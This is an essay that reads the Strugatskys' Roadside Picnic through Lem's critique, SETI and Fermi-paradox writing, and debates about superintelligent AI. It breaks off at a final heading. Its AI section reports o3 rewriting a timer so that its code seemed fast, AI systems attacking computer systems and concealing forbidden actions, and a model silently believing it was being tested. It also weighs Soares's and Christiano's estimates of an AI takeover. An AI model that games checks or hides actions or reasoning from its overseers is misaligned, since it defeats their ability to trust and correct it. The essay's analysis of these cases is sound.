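# Roadside Picnic as a metaphor for incomprehensible superintelligence

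## Lem's case that the visitors were not indifferent

*Roadside Picnic* is a 1972 science-fiction novel by the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. Before the story begins, aliens whom nobody saw came to six places on Earth and left again, an event known as the Visit. Each place is now a Zone, full of deadly hazards and of objects that nobody understands. Most of the story concerns the Zone in the town of Harmont, where people called stalkers go in illegally and bring out objects to sell.

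Dr. Pilman, a physicist with a Nobel Prize, suggests in the novel that the Visit was like a picnic by the side of a road. The picnickers drive off and leave their litter to the animals that were watching from the forest. On this picnic hypothesis, the visitors paid humans no attention and the objects in the Zone are their rubbish. Some writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence have used the novel as a picture of contact without communication. A few writers on AI have likened the visitors to a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human, that doesn't care about people.

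Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist who wrote *Solaris*, admired the book but thought Pilman had misjudged the visitors. He argued this in an afterword to the 1977 Polish edition. The journal *Science-Fiction Studies* published the afterword in English in November 1983 as "About the Strugatskys' *Roadside Picnic*".

Lem begins by praising the Strugatskys for showing the results of the Visit in close-up and never the visitors. He thinks this is the right way to write about aliens, not merely a trick to keep readers curious. H. G. Wells gave his Martians monstrous bodies and motives that remain, as Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1983) put it, "recognizable caricatures of human thinking". Wells's imitators mostly gave their invaders no motive at all. Lem considers conduct that nobody can make sense of worse than open hostility, because an enemy who plainly wants to destroy us at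 least has a definite attitude.

How the Zone works and what the visitors wanted are separate problems, and progress on the first may not help with the second. The Zone's strangest effect concerns people who lived through the Visit and later moved away: wherever they settle, accidents and natural disasters multiply. Lem tentatively suggests that something has locally disturbed the physical constants behind ordinary probability curves. If physicists confirmed this, they would know how the effect works but be no closer to knowing who the visitors were or what they wanted.

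Lem accepts the novel's portrayal of people. Wieliczko-Paluch (2016) writes in *Postapokalipsa, baśń i groza w Pikniku na skraju drogi braci Strugackich* that he was the first to notice how readily they exploit a piece of the unknown for financial, military and scientific gain. He objects to the portrayal of the visitors, and he leads up to this objection with four propositions.

Lem says the novel supplies data, and readers need not accept the characters' opinions about it, even those of a Nobel laureate. A reader may therefore theorise about the visitors as freely as Pilman does. No one, however knowledgeable, can act without risk of error, because that would require complete information, which is never available. The law of non-contradiction also applies to aliens, so either they knew that people lived on Earth or they did not, and either they had some intention toward us or they had none.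 Finally, Lem would try the simplest explanation first. If a famous magician lives next door and his flat has been silent for a long while, he is more likely to have gone out than to have turned himself into a paper clip.

Lem knows that it looks pedantic to investigate a novel as if it were a crash site. But he argues that a science-fiction writer may invent the facts but may not, as a writer of fairy tales may, invent how science reasons from them.

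### The town and the anthill

Lem doubts that the visitors left their objects in Harmont by chance. The picnickers in Pilman's analogy pull off a country road into a meadow, but Lem points out that the visitors left their objects, which are dangerous to every living thing, in the middle of a town. Urban areas cover less than one percent of the Earth's surface.

Lem does not work out how surprising one hit in six would be, so the calculation here is this report's own. It assumes that a random landing has a one percent chance of striking a city, which is a ceiling, and that the six landings are independent. The chance of at least one hit is then 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9% (roughly one in seventeen). That is bad luck but hardly the "extraordinary chance" that Lem speaks of, though the figure drops to about 3% if the chance per landing is half a percent. The chance of two or more hits is 1 − 0.99⁶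 − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.15% (one in seven hundred), so Lem's insistence that chance could not put two Zones in cities looks reasonable. He complains, fairly, that the Strugatskys never say whether another Zone lies in a settlement, though every character must know. Lem assumes that Harmont is the only one, since Pilman would hardly have thought of a picnic otherwise.

However, the landings are almost certainly not independent. In *Roadside Picnic* (Strugatsky and Strugatsky, 1972), Pilman explains that the six Zones lie on a smooth curve, like the holes left by firing several rounds at a spinning globe. Landings along a curve that crosses built-up country are each more likely to hit a city than landings along one that runs over ocean. If each site's overall chance of hitting a city is still 1%, this dependence cannot raise the chance of at least one hit above 6%, but it can raise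 the chance of two or more considerably, to 3% in the extreme case. A second Zone in a city, which Lem would have taken as decisive, would therefore be weaker evidence than he supposed. If the visitors were aiming at cities, the five landings that missed also need an explanation.

Lem uses an anthill to illustrate the difference between indifferent and hostile visitors. Picnicking near one, as in Pilman's comparison, implies total indifference to the ants. Pouring petrol over it and setting it alight implies ill will, and a great deal of it, since the arsonist has crossed interstellar space to do so. The distinction is real, but Lem's two cases leave out the driver who parks on the nest and kills the ants because he doesn't care where he parks. We would expect visitors like him to leave a Zone in a town occasionally, so the location alone does not show malice.

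The visitors may also not have known we were here, a possibility the novel's characters tend to confuse with indifference. Richard Noonan, to whom Pilman describes the picnic, asks whether the visitors never even noticed us, then falls back on asking whether they at least paid no attention. After taking Pilman home, he curses them for not having held their picnic on the Moon, which makes sense only if they knew about us. The distinction matters morally, because a driver who has not seen an anthill is in a different position from one who has seen it and doesn't care. Lem adds the case he favours, in which the visitors meant well and their gift went wrong. Humans may be unable to tell which of these explanations is true.

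### The damaged shipment

In Lem's accident hypothesis, an uncrewed, self-steering ship carrying samples of an advanced civilisation's products approached the Earth, suffered some damage and broke into six parts, which fell out of orbit one after another. On this account no visitors came, which would explain why nobody has seen one. The hypothesis also fits the curve through the Zones. According to Lem, six pieces falling from a single orbit would trace a curve indistinguishable from that of six shots at a turning sphere.

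Lem cites five features of the Zone as evidence. The first is that nearly all the objects still work in some way, and one man can carry them out on his back without dismantling anything. An "empty," for example, is a pair of saucer-sized copper discs eighteen inches apart with nothing visible between them, and it weighs fourteen pounds. Lem argues that if we dumped our wrecked cars and old bridges on Samoa, the islanders would find mostly things too big to lift. He infers that objects on a human scale were probably meant for humans, like a shipment of samples.

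This argument seems the weakest of the five. Stalkers bring out only what they can carry, so the objects on the black market are a poor sample of what is in the Zone. Pilman admits that after two decades nobody knows a thousandth of the Zone's contents, and some of the known contents, such as the patches of intensified gravity, can't be carried out. Picnic litter is also not scrap iron, since Pilman's own list of it includes a penknife and a monkey wrench, both small enough to carry and presumably in working order.

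Lem also points to the Zone's sharp boundary, which hazards such as sudden bursts of heat and a drifting fuzz do not cross. Redrick, the stalker at the centre of the book, notices it too on his way in and decides that the aliens must have been "decent guys" for putting clear bounds on their mess. Lem's explanation is that the senders, who could not rule out a crash, fitted a safety device that would survive one and confine the consequences.

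But the Zone's effects do spread beyond it. Lem himself describes the disasters that follow emigrants from Harmont. In Pilman's example, a barber moves to Detroit, and more than ninety percent of his customers die within a year. The children of stalkers are also born altered. A defender of Lem could argue that the emigrants' bad luck follows only people who were in Harmont during the Visit, as if they had been exposed to the contents before the device closed around them. Lem does not make this argument, and his statement that the device confines all of the Zone's effects to one place is false as it stands.

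Lem can more easily explain why the objects are scattered and dangerous. Containers that burst on impact would throw their contents about at random, and much of what survived would malfunction. He returns to Samoa and imagines an air drop of food, medicine and insecticide with faulty parachutes. The chocolate arrives full of poison, and the islanders may well conclude, wrongly, that someone has tried to murder them.

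The dead also rise from their graves with new tissue on their old skeletons, and a part cut off from one of them goes on living by itself. Lem thinks a purposive process is a more likely explanation than an undirected one, and infers that the visitors knew a lot about the physiology of life on Earth, though he allows that the effect might come from a remedy in their own first-aid kit. He doesn't fully explain how the crash produces it. The obvious explanation is that a medical sample designed for bodies like ours spilled. In a footnote he also sketches a ship sent to no one in particular, which chooses a planet by its temperature, oxygen and water and arrives when its cargo is near the end of its shelf life. The builders of that ship would not have needed to know anything about human backs or tissue, so in this version he loses his first and fifth pieces of evidence.

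Lem does not claim that an accident definitely happened. He argues that a single breakdown would account for everything, and that believing the visitors were too advanced to crash is an article of faith. That much seems right, but it is less clear that the accident is the simpler explanation. It requires a ship, a cargo, an intention to give, a failure, and a safety device that outlived the failure, while the picnic hypothesis requires only visitors who made a mess and left. The accident also doesn't explain why a town was hit. Debris from a ship that breaks up in orbit is no more likely to fall on a city than careless picnickers are to land on one, so Harmont was unlucky on either account. Lem does mention a variant in which the ship dropped its containers deliberately and only the packaging failed. That ship could have been aiming at people, though its accuracy would then be in doubt.

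Pilman suggests something similar in the novel. One of the hypotheses he lists for Noonan is that the visitors sent samples for humanity to study before a real meeting. Noonan likes the idea, but he can't see why they would send dangerous slime and gravity traps along with useful objects such as bracelets. Damage in transit would answer his objection, but Pilman's version doesn't include it. Lem suspects that the Strugatskys left out accidents because an accident would have made the visit less menacing. They wanted a meeting that discredits both sides, with the humans behaving basely and the visitors showing "murderous indifference", a phrase that Science Fiction Studies kept for its abstract.

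If Lem is right, the visitors had a different motive, but very little else changes. The scientists are if anything worse off, because they can no longer tell which properties of an object its designers intended and which came from the crash. Lem himself uses this to excuse their slow progress. When he praised the book, he imagined physicists who understand how the objects work but learn nothing about the visitors' aims, whereas his own hypothesis explains the aims without making the objects any easier to understand.

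In *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)*, Tereshchenko (2024) treats Lem and the Strugatskys together and defines the incomprehensible Other in their fiction as something that can change human lives, sometimes lethally, but that humans cannot affect in return. The definition does not depend on motive, so it fits both Lem's kind sender, whose parcel blew up, and a careless picnicker.

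The senders' goodwill may also have had limits. Lem holds that the more complicated a device is, the more surely it will break down over time, wherever in the cosmos it was built. If the senders knew this and sent the cargo anyway, they were risking other people's lives. Lem thinks the safety device fulfilled their duty, but the people in Harmont whom the Visit harmed might disagree.

### The monster at the end

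Lem's last complaint concerns the ending, in which Redrick leads a young man named Arthur to the Golden Sphere (the "Golden Ball" of the 1977 translation), an object in the Zone that stalkers believe can grant wishes. Lem regards this power as only a naïve popular legend that grew up after the Visit, and Pilman likewise puts the "wish machine" among the objects that scientists know from hearsay at best. Lem objects to the approach to the Sphere, where an invisible trap kills whoever comes first. Redrick knows this and lets Arthur go ahead. The scene resembles a story about a dragon's cave, with a treasure, a guardian that demands a human life, and the blackened remains of earlier seekers in place of the bones outside. This pattern leads the reader to imagine a dragon, so the visitors, whom the Strugatskys had kept unknown for the whole book, become invisible monsters.

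Lem put this to the Strugatskys. By his account, they replied that the fairy tale and the horror come together at the Sphere only in the human mind, through chance and human fantasy. Lem was not persuaded. As he had argued about the size of the objects, chance is no longer a credible explanation when too many coincidences point the same way.

The reply may have more merit than Lem allowed. George Slusser (1989) contrasts two treatments of the unknown in *Structures of Apprehension*. He describes a sceptical one in *Solaris*, where the mind tries to remain a coherent and unchanging system, and a "complementary" one in *Roadside Picnic*, where the mind takes part in the world it confronts. On that view, the stalkers who see an accursed treasure contribute something to what they see, and so does a reader who infers a monster behind it.

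The fairy tale looks deliberate. According to a summary in Science Fiction Studies (1986), Istvan Csicsery-Ronay traced the pattern through the brothers' fiction from 1963 to 1972 and found that they inverted it more and more, culminating in *Roadside Picnic*. Wieliczko-Paluch also finds it in the novel's first chapter, where a scientific expedition seeks a marvellous object and Kirill Panov, an idealist like Arthur, dies as a result. Lem had compared this expedition with Arthur's, but saw a fairy tale only in Arthur's.

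## How writers on SETI and the Fermi paradox use the novel

Few writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) cite *Roadside Picnic*. Those who do treat Pilman's guess, that the visitors stopped for a picnic and took no notice of us, as what happens in the book. None of them discusses Lem's suggestion that the objects came from a damaged shipment.

### Gilster, Chorost and the ants

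Paul Gilster, who writes the blog Centauri Dreams on interstellar exploration, brought up the novel on 8 August 2012 during an exchange with Michael Chorost, the author of *World Wide Mind*. They were discussing whether we could ever understand a civilisation fundamentally unlike ours. Gilster's post, Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012), takes two things from the book: visitors with no apparent interest in humans, and artifacts that no one can figure out. (He calls the artifacts in general "empties", which in the novel is the name for the paired copper discs only.)

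Chorost had borrowed a chart from the writer Ken Wilber that traces a society's development along four axes. Each level on one axis corresponds to the same level on the others, so conceptual thinking, a complex neocortex, village life and magical belief appear together. Gilster extends the axes far beyond us and suggests that our brains may lack the structures to understand a civilisation that far along, though he is extrapolating from a scheme based on one species. Chorost was more hopeful, citing the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that humans crossed a threshold with the scientific method, after which everything is explainable in principle. Gilster answered that even our best methods would struggle to explain the motives of a much older civilisation, unless it thought we were worth introducing itself to.

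The two men disagree less than it seems, because Deutsch's argument is most persuasive about how things work, while Gilster's doubt is about what their makers wanted. A reader of the post cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1985 that aliens would think as we do because every problem-solver faces limits of space, time and materials. But Minsky said we could converse with them only "provided they are motivated to cooperate", and the visitors in the novel show no sign of that motivation.

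Chorost then read the novel, and Centauri Dreams' *Into the Uncanny Valley* (2012), posted five days after the first piece, reports his reaction. He grants that alien intelligence may be far beyond us, but as a reader he prefers technology halfway between the known and the incomprehensible, which he calls the uncanny valley. His example is Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope*, in which an alien message harms only people clever enough to understand it, leaving them comatose or dead. He compares the message to Gödel's theorem, which he describes as proving its own unprovability.

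Gödel instead showed that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem itself has a proof, and as another reader pointed out, hundreds of logicians have understood it without going mad, so it is a better example for Deutsch than for *Macroscope*. Chorost's preference is a matter of taste in stories and doesn't make incomprehensible contact any less likely. *Roadside Picnic* also isn't entirely on the far side of his valley, because the Zone yields batteries that never run down, and people use them without knowing how they work.

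Gilster's reply adds a way to recognise that a message is beyond us even if we can't read it. In Stephen Baxter's story "Turing's Apples", analysts measure how far each element of a signal depends on the elements before it, first in pairs, then in triples and so on. Human language shows structure up to about the ninth order, and the signal in the story up to about the thirtieth. One reader objected that anyone who knew the method could build a nonsensical signal that scored as high as they liked. If so, the measure describes the signal but is weak evidence of the sender's intelligence.

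Gilster had used the novel before, in October 2009, after coming across it in a book by the archaeoastronomer Giulio Magli. Centauri Dreams' *Looking Out on a Cosmic Aegean* quotes Magli comparing students of Stonehenge and the pyramids to ants after a picnic, with no instructions left in ant language. Magli says some ancient objects puzzle us as much as the alien objects called "empties" puzzle the novel's characters.

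The comparison fits archaeology poorly, as one of Magli's own cases suggests. When a man some five thousand years dead was found in an Alpine glacier in 1991, researchers first took him for a shepherd, a shaman or a lost hunter. Later they found an arrow wound, and the blood of four people on his gear. They could correct themselves because he was human, and they knew what arrows and goatskin are for. Gilster himself extends the comparison to SETI. He suspects that any signal we pick up will be stray traffic, as enigmatic as the Zone's objects. That seems right for leaked or overheard signals, but the builders of a deliberate beacon would want to be understood and would presumably include some help with interpreting it.

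### A cure for flattering ourselves

In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) uses the novel to argue against picturing aliens as versions of ourselves. The gods of most religions looked like their worshippers, H. G. Wells's Martians behaved like colonial powers, and Marconi thought Mars was sending him the letter M in Morse code. Djorgovski's exceptions are Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which an alien ship crosses the Solar System without responding to any attempt at contact, Lem's *Solaris* and *His Master's Voice*, and *Roadside Picnic*. Djorgovski takes from the Strugatskys' novel the aliens' arrival and departure and the human attempt to reverse-engineer what they left behind, which the essay likens to ants dealing with crumbs.

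*Rama* and *Roadside Picnic* both fit in a group of books about aliens who are "not interested in humans one way or another", but *His Master's Voice* fits less easily. By Djorgovski's own summary, the message in it describes a technology that nobody can use for destruction, which sounds as if the sender took care over who might receive it. The astronomer Ćirković (2021), in *Voice of the (SF) Master*, adds that the signal promotes complex biochemical reactions, though one hypothesis in the novel is that it has no sender.

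Surveys of the Fermi paradox have drawn on other novels. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković draws on Lem, Clarke, Fred Hoyle, Karl Schroeder and Vernor Vinge, but not on the Strugatskys, and his 2021 essay on Lem doesn't mention them either. He comes close to their theme in the preface to *Velika tišina* (2020), the Serbian edition of his book *The Great Silence*. He doubts that humans and aliens could hold a meaningful dialogue, because their minds may work so differently, and he cites Lem's warning that an exchange might seem to succeed yet bring nobody anything of value.

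### What a picnic would explain

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and the argument to Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". Ćirković puts the time a civilisation needs to spread across the Galaxy at between one million and a hundred million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and most habitable planets are older still, so other civilisations have had ample time to get here.

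Hart argues from the absence of aliens on Earth, whereas the novel suggests why aliens might not contact us. If the visitors don't care about us, we should expect no greeting, however many of them there are. But in the novel they did come, and they left six Zones behind. Anyone who uses the picnic to answer Hart therefore has to claim that aliens visited Earth in the past, and say where the traces of their visit are.

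Ćirković classifies answers of this kind as "solipsist", meaning that aliens are or were nearby and our observations are at fault. The best-known example is the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens deliberately hide from us. The Strugatskys' visitors fit oddly in this class, since they don't hide what they leave behind. Djorgovski suggests that we might fail to recognise alien technology at all, like primates with a passenger jet overhead, but in Harmont nobody doubts that the objects are alien. His other suggestion, that advanced civilisations may have no wish to conquer the Galaxy, fits the novel better.

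Indifference also doesn't fully explain why the Earth has been left alone. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that no one can ever have taken over the planet for their own purposes, because that would have disrupted our evolutionary history. Zookeepers would have left the Earth alone out of concern for it, but indifferent visitors would have had no such reason, and over billions of years one of them might well have wanted the land.

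The picnic explanation also requires every civilisation within reach to be indifferent to us, since contact from just one would end the silence. Crawford raises a similar difficulty for the zoo hypothesis, that many civilisations have no reason to follow the same rules. The picnic explanation is slightly less vulnerable because the civilisations don't have to agree on anything, but they must still all behave alike.

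The Fermi paradox would remain even in Harmont, the novel's town where aliens left artifacts. Ćirković notes that discovering one alien artifact would leave us with only two known civilisations in a galaxy that ought to hold many, which is nearly as hard to explain as having only one.

### Looking for the litter

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how much of the Solar System we have checked for uncrewed probes between one and ten metres across. When we search a fraction *f* of a region finely enough to see such a probe, the chance of finding nothing is 1 − *f* if a probe is there and 1 if none is. By Bayes' theorem, finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the region contains no such probe by 1/(1 − *f*).

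Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu put *f* at 0.7 or more for the Earth, which at least triples the odds. For the Moon they put it at 0.5 or less, which at most doubles them. Their values for Mars (0.1 or less) and for the asteroid and Kuiper belts (a thousandth or less) barely change the odds. The results look more reassuring as probabilities than they should, because the calculation starts from even odds, so a place that nobody has searched still comes out as 50% likely to be empty.

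These estimates are fifteen years old, but Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, still finds little direct searching for artifacts on the surface of the Moon or Mars. Images alone may not be enough to identify an artifact, since a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder look much the same from orbit. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest also checking for unusual temperatures and minerals.

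A Zone as large and deadly as Harmont's is far easier to find than a probe. For anything like that on land, *f* is practically one, so we can be confident that nothing like the Visit has happened in recorded history. We can't be as confident about a visit a billion years ago, because erosion and plate tectonics would have destroyed most of what it left on Earth. The Moon has neither plate tectonics nor weather, so objects left there could last much longer. Noonan wishes the visitors had held their picnic on the Moon, and our searches have not ruled out a visit there that left only small, motionless litter.

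Crawford shows why old alien litter is worth looking for even if we detect no radio signals. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations exist now by multiplying the rate at which stars form by a series of factors, the last of which is a civilisation's average lifetime. If every factor but the last is set to one, a new civilisation arises each year. If each lasts a thousand years, about a thousand exist today, and the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away, plausibly out of range of our searches. But some ten billion have come and gone over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars, and any of them might have passed through here.

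Crawford doesn't believe the optimistic figures. He thinks that civilisations are either hiding or very rare, "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". His test for hidden ones is also a search for litter, but of a kind that could reach us without a visit. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019) credits Alexey Arkhipov with the principles of lunar archaeology. Arkhipov argued that any spacefaring civilisation will produce debris. Starlight would push micron-sized specks of it into interstellar space, and some would drift into the Solar System and settle in lunar soil. Hidden civilisations could keep their ships away from us but might be unable to stop the dust. We could infer from a speck of strange alloy that somebody once built things, but not whether they knew about us.

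### A duller Galaxy

Corbet also supposes that aliens find us boring. In the picnic scenario they are too far ahead of us to care, but Corbet's aliens are only modestly ahead, because technology levels off, and they have lost interest after meeting enough civilisations like their own. Under what Corbet calls "radical mundanity", the Galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, perhaps a hundred thousand. None knows any physics that we don't, and none is able or willing to build on the scale of a star.

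In Corbet's rough model of how boredom might limit exploration, the hundred thousand civilisations are spread evenly through the Galaxy's disc, their probes travel at a thousandth of the speed of light, and each civilisation stops exploring after meeting a hundred others. A civilisation reaches that limit in about 1.85 million years, after exploring out to about 560 parsecs (1,800 light-years) and seeing roughly 0.1% of the Galaxy.

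The model implies that the Sun should have had visitors, though Corbet doesn't draw this conclusion. If every civilisation explores until it has a hundred others inside its range, then by symmetry a typical star lies inside the range of about a hundred civilisations. Yet Corbet counts an alien artifact in the Solar System as a disproof of mundanity. This problem goes away if, as Corbet suggests, civilisations first detect their neighbours' stray radio emissions and never send probes. In that case radio detection is the main reason for the lack of visitors, and boredom matters less than it first appears.

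The evidence that technology levels off is also thin, because it covers only a few decades in the history of one species. Corbet cites slower growth in computing power, papers and patents that break less new ground, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. Corbet names a different weak point, which is that every civilisation in the Galaxy must decline to release self-replicating probes. The zoo and picnic explanations have the same problem, since they also require uniform behaviour.

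Astronomers can test some predictions of mundanity fairly soon. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet that leaks as much radio as the Earth at up to 200 parsecs. If it or its successors found such leakage from a civilisation with ordinary machines, Corbet would look right, and we might be "disappointed", as Corbet puts it. Decades of silence from better telescopes would count against the idea, as would a beacon or a structure built around a star. An old object on the Moon that no laboratory could explain would count heavily against it and in favour of something like the Visit. Such an object would not show that its makers were indifferent, since it would fit Lem's damaged shipment just as well.

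## How writers on AI use the novel, and how well it fits

Writers on AI rarely mention *Roadside Picnic*, and the explicit comparisons are in minor web essays. *On ASI Indifference*, on the website SciFuture, compares an artificial superintelligence to the visitors. *The Golden Sphere* (2026), from the newsletter Grounded, compares the objects in the Zone to today's AI models, stalkers to the models' users, and the Golden Sphere to the far more capable AI that companies hope to build. The better-known arguments about indifferent AI use ants, cows and horses instead. These arguments are also relevant to the novel, though they weren't written with it in mind.

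### A superintelligence that stays

Harmont survives the Visit partly because the visitors leave. A superintelligence built on Earth would already be here, and it would use the same energy and materials we need.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers an AI with no regard for us. He thinks it would destroy us because living things contain energy, and burning them would let it finish whatever it was doing sooner. The sun holds far more energy, but the AI could take both, and the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun. He also thinks we would be a threat to the AI, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Some object that we haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses are here because some people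 like them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that killing us would gain the AI almost nothing, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The AI would spare us if it were willing to give up more than that to keep us alive. Soares assumes it would give up nothing, so any gain would be reason enough to kill us. If Christiano is right about the size of the gain, even the faintest preference for or against our survival would outweigh it. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that we would spend much more than that on preserving the environment or helping aliens.

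Soares answered that he was only describing what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it with our interests. So they disagree mainly about how likely complete indifference is. Christiano still guesses that an AI takeover would have around a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly for other reasons. AI systems fighting each other might need to seize resources quickly, which would make the gain from killing people much larger for whichever side was about to lose. A weaker AI might kill people while taking control. Another commenter first guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, then lowered that guess to about 20%.

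On the picnic hypothesis, the visitors had no regard for humans but also had nothing to gain by removing them. The novel therefore shows indifference in its least dangerous form. One of Christiano's scenarios is closer to what happens in Harmont. He thinks an AI that industrialised as fast as possible could wreck the climate and kill many people incidentally, and he finds this more plausible than an AI killing people by enclosing the sun. The harm would be a by-product, as it is in the Zone, but unlike the visitors, the AI would still be there and causing more of it.

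### Ants that can talk

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with us, a common answer is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we can't communicate with ants, and not, as people usually assume, because they have nothing we couldn't simply take. She argues that ants could do useful work for us, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on a price. We can already talk to AI models, so we are better placed to trade than the ants or the people of Harmont, who never received a word from the visitors.

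Soares, partly responding to Grace, objects that a sufficiently capable AI would take us apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces. If so, being able to talk to it wouldn't save us. But we would then die because the AI was more powerful than us, not because we failed to understand each other. Pilman's picnic doesn't separate these causes, since the animals watching from the forest are both weaker than the picnickers and unable to speak to them.

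In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines the reverse of the picnic, in which people devote their lives to ants. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who have somehow been aligned by ants with the ants' interests. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In another, they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm the animals and release them next to the nests. Later humans identify the fungus killing the ants but may take only actions that an ant could recognise, which rules out an antifungal. By the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

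These humans work for the ants, yet the ants understand them no better than the people of Harmont understand the visitors. A superintelligence could likewise care about us and still be incomprehensible, so we can't infer indifference from aims we don't understand. The ants' situation is closer to Lem's well-meant shipment than to Pilman's picnic, except that what the ants receive isn't damaged.

Conitzer concedes that the analogy fails in one respect, because we make AI, whereas ants didn't make us. This doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, one whose reasoning we could follow with enough effort and help. He doubts that we can count on this, noting that we still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

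### Models as objects from the Zone

According to *The Golden Sphere*, "in 2026 we are all stalkers". Engineers choose a model's architecture, training objective and data, then train it and see what results. Nobody writes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Companies still build such models into hospitals and the legal system because they expect their competitors to do the same.

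The essay also compares the stalkers' slang with AI researchers' recent terms, such as "reward hacking" and "sandbagging". But "reward hacking" explains a model's behavior, because it means that the model has found a way to score well that its designers didn't intend, while the stalkers' word "empty" only describes what an object looks like. The essay's own example of reward hacking is worrying but easy to understand. The evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast piece of code, and o3 rewrote the timer so that the running time came out close to zero.

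The Zone's objects are incomprehensible in their workings, their purpose and their makers' aims. AI models come from companies whose aims are of a familiar human kind, even if we may not believe what those companies state in their tax filings. *The Golden Sphere* uses OpenAI's filings to trace how the company's stated mission changed between 2016 and 2024. We also know what the models are for, at least in the sense that people build them to answer questions and write code. That leaves their workings, and not knowing how something works doesn't by itself make its users stalkers. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain.

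The models also learn from something familiar, human writing. Ted Underwood (2021), in *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning*, compares them to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, an endless library of books that nobody has read. Underwood writes that the library "is not a robot, an alien, or a god" but an extrapolation of human culture. The comparison fits what a model learns from better than what it now does. Underwood was writing about systems that had no goals and tended to wander when they wrote for pages, and companies have since turned their models into agents that carry out long tasks.

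We can also look inside a model, though not yet well enough to explain everything it does. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work, but over the past year has turned towards research that could help with safety within about eighteen months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that examine a model's internal activity are becoming more important because what the model writes is becoming less informative.

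*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the state. It doesn't directly reward the text for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its internal state reflected a belief that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

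Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful about a full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks that most neurons in far larger models are now understandable too. This is compatible with Lindsey's change of course, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell us why the whole model did something, but it is still far more than Pilman's colleagues have learned about the Zone.

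A model is harder to deal with than a Zone object in one respect, because it may be pursuing something. People in Harmont don't have to wonder whether an empty is hiding something from them, but Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then have to find out what the system was "thinking" when it acted.

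### Checking an answer without understanding its source

We can sometimes check what an AI produces without knowing how the AI made it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, appeared. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) describes how people rushed to check it with a program he had just written, which was itself formally verified. The check doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so it would have worked just as well on one that a stalker had carried out of the Zone.

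It only covers the statement that somebody wrote down in Lean, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use the language, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't even state the paper's main result. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

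Even a correct statement can be hard for a person to check. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom was able to prove it.

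We can use a proof without understanding how the model found it, but somebody still has to understand what it proves. With an empty, nobody knows what it is supposed to do, so nobody can tell whether it is working. Much of what people ask of AI falls between these cases. For example, whether a patient should stop taking a medicine often has a right answer, but no proof checker can verify it.

### The wish and the measure

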